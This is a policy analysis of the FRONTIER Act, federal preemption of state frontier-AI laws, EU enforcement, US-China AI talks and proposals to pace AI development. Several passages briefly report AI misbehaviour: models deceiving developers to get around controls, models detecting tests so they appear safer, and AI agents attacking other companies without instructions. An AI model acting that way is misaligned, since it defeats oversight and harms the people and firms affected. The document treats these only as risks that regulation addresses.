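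In return, states would have been barred for three years from enforcing laws "specifically regulating" the development of AI models. Trahan's office argued that the time limit would force Congress to return to the subject. It described the three frontier laws, in California, New York and Illinois, as "federalized", since similar duties would apply nationally. But its list of displaced laws also included a California requirement that developers publish summaries of their training data, and part of another California law that makes large AI companies watermark the images, audio and video their systems generate. The draft would have replaced the binding watermarking rule with voluntary standards.

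Bullock called the draft the best federal framework yet proposed, but thought its preemption made it harmful on balance. He argued that most of the AI safety community would have supported the draft or stayed neutral if it had clearly displaced only the three frontier laws. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) reported that industry, labor and civil society groups all opposed the draft. Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026) reported that the White House had been skeptical of any strict requirements on companies.

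### The FRONTIER Act as introduced

On July 23, Obernolte and Trahan introduced the frontier part alone as the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists three Republican and three Democratic sponsors. The bill keeps the published safety plans, the licensed verifiers and the daily fines of up to $1 million, but changes many other provisions.

| | June draft | FRONTIER Act, July 23 |
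|---|---|---|
| Main regulator | CAISI | A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security |
| Audit of whether a developer follows its plan | Every six months, for large developers | Every year, for large developers |
| Review of whether the plan is adequate | Every six months, for large developers | At least every six months, for very large developers only |
| Ordinary deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours |
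| Power to stop a model | Court injunctions | Court injunctions and emergency orders from the Secretary of Commerce |
| Protection for whistleblowers | For those who report violations of federal AI law | None |
| Money for the regulator | $100 million a year authorized | No sum named |
| Time limit on preemption | Three years | None |

To count as "very large," a developer must have more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending, both over 36 months. A company that took in $1 billion a year would fall short of the revenue threshold, so under the bill it would face only a check that it followed its plan. Under the draft, it would have faced a review of whether the plan was adequate.

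But the bill drops the $50 million revenue test for the basic duties. Anyone who trains a frontier model would have to report critical incidents and publish a report on each new model by the time it is released. The bill keeps the draft's reports on catastrophic risks from models that large developers use internally, and the regulator would normally receive a summary every three months. These reports matter because a developer may use its strongest model for months before anyone outside can.

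The deadline became shorter, but some of the incident rules became weaker. A failed safeguard no longer counts as an incident by itself. The sponsors added cases where a model deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if the deception shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

The bill also leaves unclear whether a developer must fix what the verifier finds. After receiving a report, the company has 14 days to describe what it has done or intends to do, and the verifier then has seven days to give an opinion on whether that is adequate. The company can be fined for missing these steps, but the section sets no fine for an inadequate answer. Bullock had criticized the draft for the same gap. The regulator might close it, because the bill requires the Under Secretary to write rules on "circumstances mandating corrective action", though a company could argue that Congress meant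 those rules for verifiers.

Verifiers' main reason to be careful is the risk of losing their license. The regulator must revoke it if models they approved turn out to have been inadequately protected, though a verifier could keep its license if it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the developer ignored. Lawsuits pose little threat. If a model they had assessed caused a catastrophe, victims could sue them only over deaths or serious injuries caused by willful misconduct, and would have to prove the misconduct by clear and convincing evidence.

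### What states would lose and keep

Section 9(b) bars states and cities from adopting or enforcing any requirement that "imposes new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas: disclosure of information about catastrophic risks, outside audits of how developers manage those risks, and incident reports to government. Rep. Lori Trahan's office names SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as the intended targets.

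If the word "new" means duties that go beyond the federal ones, or duties that states create after the bill passes, part or all of SB 53 might survive. The sponsors plainly intend otherwise, but a court would start with the bill's text.

The ban's reach beyond frontier models is also unclear. The bill's definition of catastrophic risk covers only frontier models, so states could probably still require safety plans for smaller ones. But the part on incident reports refers to safety incidents involving "an AI model" of any kind. If a state required chatbot companies to tell its health department whenever an adult user was hospitalized after following the chatbot's advice, the companies could argue that Section 9(b) forbids this. The state would reply that the heading above those words mentions only "frontier AI".

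Four savings clauses list what states may still do. They may

- apply general laws that do not target AI developers,
- regulate the businesses and people who use AI, for example through privacy or civil rights law,
- protect minors from harm caused by AI systems, and
- set rules for their own agencies' purchase and use of AI.

A state could therefore punish an employer whose hiring software discriminates, or require age checks on a chatbot. A whistleblower law like the one in SB 53 would probably be allowed too, since it falls outside the three forbidden areas.

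States might keep some powers stronger than the ones they lose. For example, Section 9(b) does not obviously prohibit a state from requiring every developer to be able to shut down its own models, because that is not a disclosure, audit or incident-reporting requirement. The developers' best reply is that the clause protecting state rules on AI use excludes rules that impose duties on how developers train or release models. But that exclusion limits only what the clause protects, so a court would have to decide whether Congress had displaced such a law by implication.

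The bill has no time limit on any of this. If taking power from the states proved to be a mistake, Congress would have to pass another law to reverse it, whereas under the draft it could have waited for the restrictions to expire. Trahan's November rewrite would remove much of this problem by letting states exceed the federal rules.

### The power to stop a model

The most forceful part of the FRONTIER Act is Section 8, which lets the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". A provisional order lasts up to 45 days. The developer has ten days to ask for a hearing, at which the Secretary must justify the order with adequate evidence. A final order lasts 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it only after making a new finding of danger. Disobeying an order could cost $10 million a day, and willful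 disobedience could lead to up to ten years in prison.

The threshold for these orders may be lower than it appears. The sponsors define an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending" one. On a literal reading, the Secretary could stop a model that poses a present risk of a disaster still years away. Courts could not review a provisional order until a final one followed, except on constitutional grounds, so a company might lose access to its best model for over a month before a judge considered whether the danger was real.

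Section 8 would also restrain the government. On June 12, 2026, the administration used its power over exports to bar Anthropic from giving foreign nationals access to its Fable 5 model. Bullock writes that this in practice forced the company to withdraw the model from public use. He criticizes the government for using legal powers designed for other purposes and for denying Anthropic due process. The FRONTIER Act would make Section 8 the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. Companies would get a hearing, written reasons and a deadline.

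The AI Kill Switch Act, H.R. 9917, would also let a federal department order a shutdown. The two bills would work poorly together if Congress passed both as they stand. Under the FRONTIER Act, no other law authorizes such an order unless it expressly refers to Section 8, so companies could challenge a shutdown under the Kill Switch Act if that Act lacked the reference.

A shutdown power is also of little use to officials who do not know which model is dangerous. To address this, the FRONTIER Act requires a verifier to notify the Secretary within 72 hours of finding an imminent catastrophic risk. This is a good reason to put audits and emergency powers in the same law.

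### Where the developers stand

OpenAI's position has changed more than once. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, told a Senate panel in May 2023 that a federal agency should license the most capable models. In March 2025 the company proposed to the White House a voluntary federal partnership that would give participating developers relief from state laws. In September 2026, Reuters reported, OpenAI called for mandatory national safety rules.

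Anthropic has been more willing to accept state law while there is no federal one. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, opposed the ten-year moratorium in a *New York Times* essay in June 2025 and proposed a federal transparency standard that could supersede state laws. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 that September, though it said it preferred national rules. Google told the White House in March 2025 that it supported federal preemption of state laws on frontier models.

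Developers would benefit from exchanging several sets of duties for one. They already publish safety plans under California law, so a similar federal requirement would add little burden, and preemption would protect them from stricter state laws later. The exchange may still be good for the public. But a company's support for federal duties is more convincing if it continues when the states keep their powers, and the November rewrite gives developers a chance to show whether they would support federal duties on those terms.

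### Would the bargain hold?

Under this bargain, states give up some of their power and companies accept national duties. It can fail if states lose that power but the companies' duties do not take effect.

The FRONTIER Act sets no later starting date for its preemption clause, Section 9(b), so states would lose the powers it covers as soon as the Act became law. Large developers, however, would have a year to publish their plans and arrange their first compliance audits. During that year, if courts read the clause as the sponsors do, California could not enforce its own requirement to publish and follow a plan, and no federal requirement would yet apply.

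The adequacy reviews could take much longer to begin. Very large developers don't have to hire a verifier until a year after the Under Secretary licenses the first one able to take on a client. The bill gives the Under Secretary 180 days to write the licensing rules but sets no deadline for granting a license. An Under Secretary who disliked the reviews could postpone them indefinitely by licensing nobody, and the states still could not require their own.

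The sponsors could fix both problems by suspending each state rule only while a matching federal duty is in force. This would also protect against a later Congress repealing the duties but keeping the preemption. The June draft had a cruder safeguard. Its preemption would have ended after three years while the duties on companies continued, so the states would have regained their powers unless Congress acted.

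Weak enforcement is a more immediate worry. Bullock notes that Howard Lutnick, the Secretary of Commerce, has generally been skeptical of AI safety concerns. Trahan's office answered this objection to the draft by saying that state attorneys general could enforce the federal rules themselves, "so the federal government isn't a single point of failure." The FRONTIER Act keeps that arrangement, which offers real protection if the federal government ignores violations.

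State enforcement would help much less if the federal government wrote weak rules. If the Under Secretary decided that two vague pages were an acceptable safety plan, a state attorney general could sue a company that published nothing, but probably not one that published the two pages. The US Attorney General could also block a state's lawsuit by suing first over the same violation, and then pursue the case slowly. Only the Secretary of Commerce could issue an emergency order.

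Bullock answers that even a badly run federal system would give a later administration the legal powers to act once it took the danger seriously. This is a persuasive argument for creating the system, since Congress may not be able to build one quickly in a crisis. It is a less persuasive argument for preemption, because states would have to give up their own rules while waiting for that administration.

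The bill could also fail to cover new risks. Better training methods tend to reduce the computing power needed for a given ability. If the amount halved every year, an ability that took 10^26 operations today would take about 1.25 × 10^25 in three years, and a model with that ability would fall outside the bill. The Under Secretary could raise the threshold but not lower it. The bill's definition of catastrophic risk might allow states to regulate these models, but then the federal government would supervise the largest models while fifty states supervised smaller ones that were just as dangerous.

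The states could do less about cheaply trained models above the threshold. A developer that spent $600 million on AI over three years and trained a frontier model would have to publish a report on the model and disclose incidents. But it would not need a safety plan or an annual audit, which are required only at a billion dollars in spending, and Section 9(b) would stop any state from requiring either.

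## The case for letting states go further

Every American law that makes frontier developers publish safety plans or report dangerous incidents is a state law. People who defend these laws often accept that a good federal law would be better. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator from Utah, told a Washington panel in December 2026 that the federal government should handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines, Keith reported. But he opposed broad preemption, especially a freeze on state laws, arguing that "three years is a lifetime in AI."

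The simplest argument for the states is that they acted while Congress did not. State legislators introduced 1,134 AI bills in 2025, according to a count by the trade group CCIA cited in Broadband Breakfast. Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who runs the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, told Roll Call that state lawmakers had been a "backstop" while Congress stalled. Voters also seem to want more rules. *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026) cites a survey in which 65 percent of Americans, including 53 percent of Republicans, thought the government had done too little to regulate AI. That is a reason to regulate AI, but it doesn't show which level of government people would prefer.

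This argument is much weaker once Congress passes a law. Those who want states to be free to exceed a federal standard need reasons that would still hold after that.

### Laboratories

The best-known argument comes from Supreme Court Justice Louis Brandeis. In 1932 the Court struck down an Oklahoma law that required a license to open an ice business. Brandeis dissented in *New State Ice Co. v. Liebmann*, writing that a single state may "serve as a laboratory" and try new policies "without risk to the rest of the country". Fiefia used the same image on the Washington panel.

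The argument has held up well in other fields. Massachusetts required its residents to have health insurance in 2006, and Congress adopted a similar national plan four years later. California passed a law in 2002 that made companies tell people when hackers had stolen their data. By 2018 all fifty states had such a law, though Congress had still not passed a general one, so a useful experiment can spread among the states without Congress.

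Brandeis's argument fits frontier AI less well, because he was thinking of experiments that stay inside one state, and a developer sells the same model everywhere. For the same reason, nobody can compare outcomes between states. Suppose California's SB 53 cuts the yearly chance of a catastrophe from 1 percent to half a percent. In most years there would be no catastrophe with or without the law, and Ohio could not serve as a control group, because people there use the models that California regulates.

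States can still learn how well their procedures work, including whether companies report incidents on time, whether published plans are specific enough to hold companies to, and whether auditors find problems. California has already shown that requiring companies to publish a plan does not guarantee a good one, since xAI could comply with a barebones document.

Congress has also started to copy the states. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) concludes that the frontier provisions of the June draft borrow heavily from the laws of California, New York and Illinois. In the FRONTIER Act, the sponsors shortened the deadline for incident reports to 72 hours, the same deadline New York and Illinois already used.

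### From a veto to SB 53

California's first attempt at a frontier AI law failed when Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in 2024. The bill, by state senator Scott Wiener, would have required safeguards against catastrophic harm and created a state Board of Frontier Models to oversee developers. It would also have required companies to be able to turn off the models they controlled, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024). Companies would have had 72 hours to report an incident.

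Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29, 2024. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), he objected that it covered only the largest and most expensive models. He argued that smaller, specialized models might prove just as dangerous, so the bill could give the public "a false sense of security". He also objected that it would apply strict standards to a large model's most basic functions, whether or not anyone used the model in a high-risk setting. He wanted any law to rest on evidence about how AI capabilities were developing.

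Newsom's objection about smaller models is weak. A law that covers some of the dangerous models is better than none, unless it makes people careless about the rest. He later signed SB 53, which also selects models by computing power. His point about basic functions is also weak, because a model used mostly to draft emails may still be able to help someone make a pathogen. His demand for evidence was more reasonable.

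Newsom disagreed with people who said California had no role in regulating risks to national security. He wrote that a California-only approach "may well be warranted", especially if Congress did nothing.

He then asked three academics, Fei-Fei Li, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and Jennifer Tour Chayes, to lead a study of what the state should do. Their study, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), endorses no particular bill. Much of it concerns what should count as evidence. It argues that legislators need not wait for a disaster, because careful prediction is evidence too. For example, nobody has to watch a nuclear weapon explode to know that it would do enormous harm.

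Bommasani and colleagues also recognized that rules may turn out to be useless if they come too early and may not prevent the harm if they come too late. They proposed beginning with rules that produce evidence. If companies must disclose how they test their models and report what goes wrong, legislators will know more when they decide whether to require anything stricter. For comparison, they cited tobacco companies, which weakened states' efforts to protect consumers by suppressing research on the harm from smoking. They recommended disclosure, outside evaluation, incident reporting and protection for whistleblowers.

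Their evidence had also grown since the veto. OpenAI's o3 model had outperformed 94 percent of expert virologists. Models could also often detect a test, so the results might make them look safer than they were.

SB 53 follows much of this advice. It drops SB 1047's shutdown requirement, new board and 72-hour deadline. At one stage, a state assembly committee sought amendments that would have made developers at least disclose whether they could shut a model down, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. The same amendments set the revenue threshold for a large developer at $100 million, compared with $500 million in the final law. The legislature left out mandatory audits, although the experts had recommended outside evaluation.

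Newsom signed SB 53 exactly one year after vetoing SB 1047, which is fast for a legislature and supports the claim that states can correct their mistakes quickly. Colorado also acted quickly, replacing its AI Act before it took effect, though a critic could fairly call this proof that states pass bad laws. Even so, Colorado's mistake cost developers much less than a federal one would if Congress took ten years to fix it.

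### New York, Illinois and private verifiers

New York's RAISE Act followed in December 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it after agreeing with legislators on changes that brought it closer to SB 53. Illinois then enacted SB 315, the only one of the three laws that requires outside audits. The Future of Privacy Forum found that the state laws define frontier models and catastrophic risk in broadly similar ways.

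| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | Illinois, SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | More than 10^26 operations; heavier duties above $500 million in yearly revenue | Same as California | More than 10^26 operations; heavier duties for large developers |
| Main duties | Publish and follow a safety plan; publish a report on each new model; report incidents | Publish and follow a safety plan; report incidents | Publish and follow a safety plan; report incidents; hire an auditor |
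| Reporting deadline | 15 days, or 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Outside audits | No | No | Yes, for large developers |
| Largest penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, or $3 million for a repeat violation | Between $1 million and $3 million |
| Dates | In force since January 1, 2026 | In force from January 1, 2027 | Enacted in 2026 |

Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026) gives New York's start date, and *A view from DC*, by the privacy association IAPP, gives the penalty range.

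The penalties are the weakest part of these laws. A $3 million fine is 0.015 percent of revenue for a developer that takes in $20 billion a year, and such a company might decide that a late incident report was worth the fine. The federal bills are much stricter, with fines of up to $1 million a day. Under a federal floor, a developer would face both the federal fines and Illinois's audits.

An early version of SB 813, a 2025 California bill by state senator Jerry McNerney, would have had the state approve private organizations to certify AI models. A developer that earned a certificate would have gained some protection in lawsuits over harm its model caused. The state would not have needed to hire many experts, and developers would have had a reason to cooperate. But developers would have chosen and paid the certifiers, as they do with Illinois's auditors, and a certificate from a lenient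 certifier could have weakened a victim's case in court. The FRONTIER Act uses similar private verifiers but requires the largest developers to hire one.

### The California effect

A state law can change what companies do nationwide. The political scientist David Vogel called this the California effect in *Trading Up* (1995), after the state's rules on car exhaust. Congress had let California set tighter limits than the federal ones and later let other states adopt them. Carmakers often found it cheaper to build one car that met the strict limits than two versions.

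Whether a rule spreads in this way depends on what the alternatives cost. Suppose it would cost a developer $20 million to follow a state's rule nationwide and $50 million to maintain a separate version of its model for that state. The developer would follow the rule everywhere. If nationwide compliance cost $200 million, it would build the separate version. If both options cost more than the developer earned in the state, it would stop selling there.

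SB 53's effects spread beyond California even more easily than those of a rule about cars, because anyone can read a safety plan published for Californians. Newsom seems to have wanted this. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, he called the law a blueprint for other states in his signing statement.

Laws on disclosure and audits barely change the product, so the complaint that one state is making policy for everybody has little force against them. The states' defenders also point out that Congress can step in when it dislikes a particular rule, as it did in 2025 when it voted to revoke California's permission to phase out sales of new gasoline cars.

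The complaint is stronger against a state law that delays a release for the whole country, and a federal floor would still allow such a law. Congress could address this with a narrow exception. States could go further on disclosure, audits and incident reports, but only the federal government could delay or stop a model.

### A Republican bill in Utah

Lawmakers in both Democratic and Republican states have proposed frontier safety laws. In Utah, Fiefia, who used to work in technology sales at Google, wrote HB 286. The bill would have required large developers to publish a safety plan and report incidents to the state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy within 15 days, and it would have let whistleblowers sue developers that punished them. It also went further than California's law by requiring a child protection plan for any of these developers' chatbots with at least a million monthly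 users that minors could foreseeably access.

HB 286 cleared a state House committee without a dissenting vote. On February 12, 2026, the White House Office of Intergovernmental Affairs wrote to state senate majority leader Kirk Cullimore that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it "unfixable", according to Broadband Breakfast. The bill died in the senate. Bills die for many reasons, but a letter like that from a Republican president's staff must have weighed heavily with a Republican majority leader.

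On June 23 Fiefia challenged a sitting state senator, Dan McCay, in the Republican primary and won by 69.5 percent to 30.5. He has since won the seat, and Keith reported that he plans to bring the bill back in the coming session. The primary shows that a Republican can defy the White House on frontier AI and still win easily, though one primary cannot show that voters cared about the issue.

### More than one overseer

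The White House letter also illustrates an argument about capture, in which an agency starts to serve the industry it regulates, or politicians who favor that industry. Suppose each overseer has a 30 percent chance of being captured. A single overseer then leaves the public unprotected 30 percent of the time, while four would all fail less than 1 percent of the time if their chances of capture are independent.

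The real advantage of having several overseers is smaller, because the same few companies lobby every government. It also depends on the task. A single honest overseer is enough to expose a problem, since a warning published in Illinois is just as useful in Texas. But if four states could each block a model, and each had an independent 10 percent chance of doing so by mistake, the chance of at least one mistaken block would be 34 percent. The advantage therefore supports letting states demand information, but it is a poor reason to let each of them stop a release.

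State attorneys general could also help enforce a single federal standard, as Trahan's office proposed for the June draft, though they could not strengthen a weak one. Her office's *Trahan Obernolte AI Framework FAQ* (2026) compares this arrangement to the Clean Air Act, which is an odd precedent for a single standard because it lets California set stricter emissions limits for cars.

### A floor in place of a ceiling

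On June 16, 203 state legislators from 42 states, including Fiefia, responded to the June draft with a letter opposing the three-year freeze in Trahan's bargain. They warned that technology companies would "almost certainly weaponize such a provision in court". The signers were fewer than 3 percent of the country's state legislators.

Their fear of lawsuits was reasonable. The draft would have displaced laws "specifically regulating" the development of AI models. If a state required chatbots to refuse to discuss suicide methods with children, a company could argue that the law regulated development because complying would mean training its model differently. A judge might well reject that argument, but the state could spend years in court defending its law.

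Trahan also faced opposition from progressives in her home state of Massachusetts, where Carson's group was running advertisements urging her to change course, according to Axios' *Trahan faces progressive pushback over federal AI regulation plan* (2026). In the House, the co-chairs of a Democratic commission on AI, including Ted Lieu of California, said the draft could not "serve as the basis for productive dialogue".

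The FRONTIER Act narrowed the preemption but kept federal rules as a ceiling on state law. Americans for Responsible Innovation welcomed some of the changes but objected that states would lose their laws years before federal verification was ready.

On November 19, Trahan published a new section-by-section summary that would reverse this part of the bill. The federal law would override weaker state laws but leave more protective ones in place, "to create a federal floor" (quoted in Broadband Breakfast, *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill Into House Democratic*, 2026). She had not released the full text by the end of the month. Lau and colleagues relay a Politico report that she would also expand incident reporting and add audits for AI systems that help build new models with little human involvement. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Trahan might go ahead without him.

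Lieu's view matters because House Democrats elected him caucus chair, their fourth-highest post in the chamber, the day before Trahan's summary appeared. He has said he would reject a bill that treats federal standards as a ceiling, and he is drafting one that would set a federal floor for testing, auditing and disclosure. He does accept some preemption, and said in December 2025 that federal rules could displace state ones once Congress had set a "reasonable standard". Wiener, who wrote both SB 1047 and SB 53, will join the House in January. According to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), he wants national safety standards with independent verification and fines.

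Democrats still cannot pass a federal floor alone. They will have at least 56 seats in the Senate, where most bills need 60 votes to overcome a filibuster, and Trump could veto whatever passes. But deadlock favors the states over the industry, because state laws stay in force in the meantime. Democrats also won full control of six more state governments in November, so more states may pass such laws in 2027.

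### Would a floor leave the patchwork in place?

Industry's main objection, which is largely correct, is that a federal floor would not give companies the single rulebook they want. A floor removes only the weaker state laws, which are usually the least trouble because a company that meets the federal standard will often meet them too. The stricter laws, which cost companies more, would remain.

The states' defenders reply that stricter rules can differ without conflicting. Suppose a model escapes its developer's control on a Monday morning but threatens nobody's life. New York and Illinois require a report by Thursday morning, and California allows 15 days. The developer can write one report by Thursday and send it to all three, with some changes to the forms. Complying would be harder if the states defined incidents differently, because the developer's lawyers would have to check every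 event against several definitions.

States can reduce the duplication themselves. SB 53 allows California to accept a report made under federal law in place of its own if the federal standard is at least equivalent. Congress can help by setting a high floor. On the December panel, Alan Butler of the privacy group EPIC suggested that Congress find the strongest protections in state law and match them, which would leave states with less reason to add more. But some states would probably still add more, so a floor would not give companies certainty about next year's rules.

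### Who decides which law is more protective?

Deadlines and fines are easy to compare, but other rules protect people in one way and expose them in another. If a state made developers publish detailed results from tests of a model's cyberattack skills, independent researchers could check the company's claims, but criminals could read the results too. A federal rule that let companies redact those details might be more or less protective, depending on which danger worries you more.

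Federal medical privacy rules have had to address this problem for more than twenty years. They leave "more stringent" state laws in force and define the phrase one provision at a time, so a state law that gives patients greater access to their own records counts as more stringent. The system works, although a hospital chain with patients in several states still needs lawyers to compare the rules. Congress could write a similar definition for frontier AI, stating for instance that a shorter deadline or an additional audit always counts as more protective.

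Congress would have to choose who decides the cases that such a list did not settle. A federal agency would be quicker than the courts and would understand the technology better. But it could also weaken the floor without repealing anything, because a Secretary of Commerce who disliked state regulation could rule that one strict law after another was less protective than the federal standard. States would be safer with judges, even though developers could then bring the kind of lawsuits that the 203 legislators warned about.

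## The case for oversight above the nation

Even the strictest frontier AI law Congress could pass would not bind a company in China that sold nothing in America. Supporters of federal law argue that a careful state cannot protect its residents from a careless developer elsewhere, and the same is true of countries. A virus engineered with a Chinese or American model could reach both countries.

Suppose American and Chinese developers each create a 2 percent chance per year of a catastrophe that would harm both countries, and audits would halve the risk from any country that required them. With no audits, both countries face a yearly risk of almost 4 percent. If only the United States requires audits, the risk falls to about 3 percent. China benefits as much as America does, though only American companies pay. If both require them, the risk falls to about 2 percent. Each country can therefore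 reduce the risk by acting alone, but each has a reason to wait for the other.

A country that acts alone may also fall behind. More than a thousand employees of AI companies wrote in *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) that "each company—and country" is under intense pressure not to slow down unilaterally. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the companies' position to a game in which each player gains by refusing to cooperate, but all would do better by cooperating.

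Very few countries would need to cooperate at first. The United States has about 75 percent of the world's AI computing capacity, China 15 percent and the European Union 5 percent, according to The Korea Times' *AI race needs a brake pedal* (2026). The American and Chinese governments could therefore cover about 90 percent of it. But the same figures weaken the claim that national rules are useless, since a strict American law would cover most of the world's capacity on its own. That law would offer less protection if foreign developers caught up, or if somebody stole a powerful model and ran it abroad.

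### A union that legislates for its members

The EU's AI Act applies directly in all 27 member states, so a developer cannot find softer rules by moving from Paris to Dublin. But enforcement is divided among several bodies, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). The European Commission's AI Office supervises general-purpose models, while national authorities supervise most other AI systems. If a bank in Lyon buys credit-scoring software that another company built on an American model, French regulators check the software and the AI Office deals with the model's developer.

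The legislators justified central supervision of models in the Act's preamble as the best use of expertise at the Union level. Few people can test a model for biological or cyber risks, and 27 national offices would have competed for them to examine the same handful of models. Europe's privacy law shows another problem with national supervision. It puts the country where a company has its European headquarters in charge of the largest cases. This made Ireland responsible for many American technology companies, and other countries' regulators complained that it moved too slowly.

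Regulators who already inspect medical devices or banks are better placed than the AI Office to oversee uses of AI in those industries, because they know the industries better. America's governors want a similar division of oversight, with states taking the role that member countries have in the EU.

Developers had to comply with the rules on general-purpose models from August 2025, but the European Commission could not enforce them for another year. The Commission says that during that year the AI Office discussed compliance with developers, most of whom had signed a voluntary code of practice. Developers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

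Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand documents, access models to evaluate them, impose fines, and order developers to reduce risks, according to WSGR Data Advisor (2026), a law firm's website. It can also restrict a model's sale or order its withdrawal from the European market. The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* notes that these powers cover any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever it is headquartered, and that the Commission can fine a company just for refusing to provide information.

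The largest fine is 15 million euros or 3 percent of worldwide annual revenue, whichever is higher. A developer that takes in $20 billion a year could owe $600 million. Under the FRONTIER Act, breaking one rule for a year would cost the same company at most $365 million.

The AI Office may not have enough people to use these powers. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain, which judged the planned staff and budget inadequate and recommended having at least 160 people supervise general-purpose models by 2030.

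The EU's power over foreign developers also depends on their wish to sell in Europe. A Chinese laboratory that sold nothing there could ignore the Act, and the Act exempts AI systems used only for military or national security purposes. Other countries could not easily copy the arrangement, because Europe's governments spent decades building a common legislature and a court whose rulings they accept. Few people expect the United States and China to do the same.

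### An agreement between the leading powers

Washington and Beijing have to rely on promises to each other. In November 2024 they agreed that humans, not AI, should make decisions about using nuclear weapons. They went further when Xi Jinping visited the White House in September 2026, and each government announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for telling the other about incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two statements, which are nearly identical, though the American one uses "Super Intelligence", President Trump's preferred name for AI.

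Trump and Xi seemed to want different things from the talks. Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026) reported that Trump had said before the summit that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is", while Xi stressed that it must remain under human control.

US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads the American side in the talks, said in a November 10 speech that he also expected the countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release (ChinaTechNews, *US-China AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). A week later, the public statements still did not specify who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert (EconoTimes, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*, 2026).

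Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen that month. Bessent then told CNBC they had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. This is a promising principle, but VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that it appeared in no written statement from the talks. Without a text, it is hard to know what counts as "major", and a drone that chose its own target might not qualify.

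The rivalry continued. Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* reported that in the week of the Shenzhen meeting, the administration restricted Chinese companies' ability to rent advanced chips in other countries.

The incident channel will be of little use unless each government knows what its own companies are doing. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, said both countries would first need to make their major AI companies report serious incidents, then agree on which ones to pass on. Kyle Chan, a researcher at Brookings, gave the example of an accidental AI cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. The FRONTIER Act would create the federal reporting system that Triolo thinks the channel needs.

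Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, told a panel that the September results might be close to the most the two countries' relations allow. He still thought talks could help both governments understand the risks.

### Proposals to slow down together

The incident channel is for telling the other side when something has gone wrong. *Pacing the Frontier*, published on July 28, 2026, asks for a way to slow AI development before that happens. It calls on the US government to support an international effort to develop "the technical and governance tools" for deliberately pacing automated AI research, in which AI systems do much of the work of building their successors. Its 1,171 original signatories included Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI.

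The letter's signatories did not ask anyone to slow down yet, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. That made the letter easier to sign. OpenAI responded that AI development might at some point accelerate so much that the world would need to pace it, according to The Business Times' *Tech employees call for US-backed global effort to manage risks*.

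Even some people who doubt that pacing AI development is a good idea want governments to prepare for it. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues at the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, write that they are not certain pacing would do more good than harm, partly because governments might regulate badly. If it became necessary, they would set danger thresholds for automated research and encourage any company that crossed one to move resources from the riskiest work to making AI safer. The institute recommends that the United States use its dialogue with China to write joint guidelines and prepare ways to verify them.

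Amodei went further in September. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he argued that companies must improve their models more slowly, because AI had begun to speed up its own development and OpenAI's agents had attacked other companies without instructions. He thought an extra year or two for safety research could greatly reduce the danger, and he proposed three steps.

1. Every frontier company gives outside evaluators continuing access much like an employee's, so that they can check whether it keeps its safety promises. Anthropic committed to this without waiting for anyone else.
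2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and limits on the speed of unchecked progress. Governments would have to help, since competitors who agree to slow down together might break antitrust law.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, above all China, with serious attention to checking compliance.

For the third step, Amodei would begin with narrow agreements, such as a ban on AI help with biological weapons and a requirement to test powerful models before release. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, the two countries might later agree on a "speed limit" for AI that improves itself. Until then, he wants to keep advanced chips out of China, and he thinks a wider American lead over the next three to five years would leave more room to negotiate.

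China has reason to distrust this plan, which *Global Times*, a newspaper owned by the Chinese Communist Party, described as an attempt to preserve Washington's "monopolistic hegemony" (quoted in Alberto, *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*). Salib argues that China will reject any deal that keeps it permanently in second place, and that the United States must therefore be ready to threaten "throttling" to get a mutual deal (*How to Make an AI Deal With China*, 2026).

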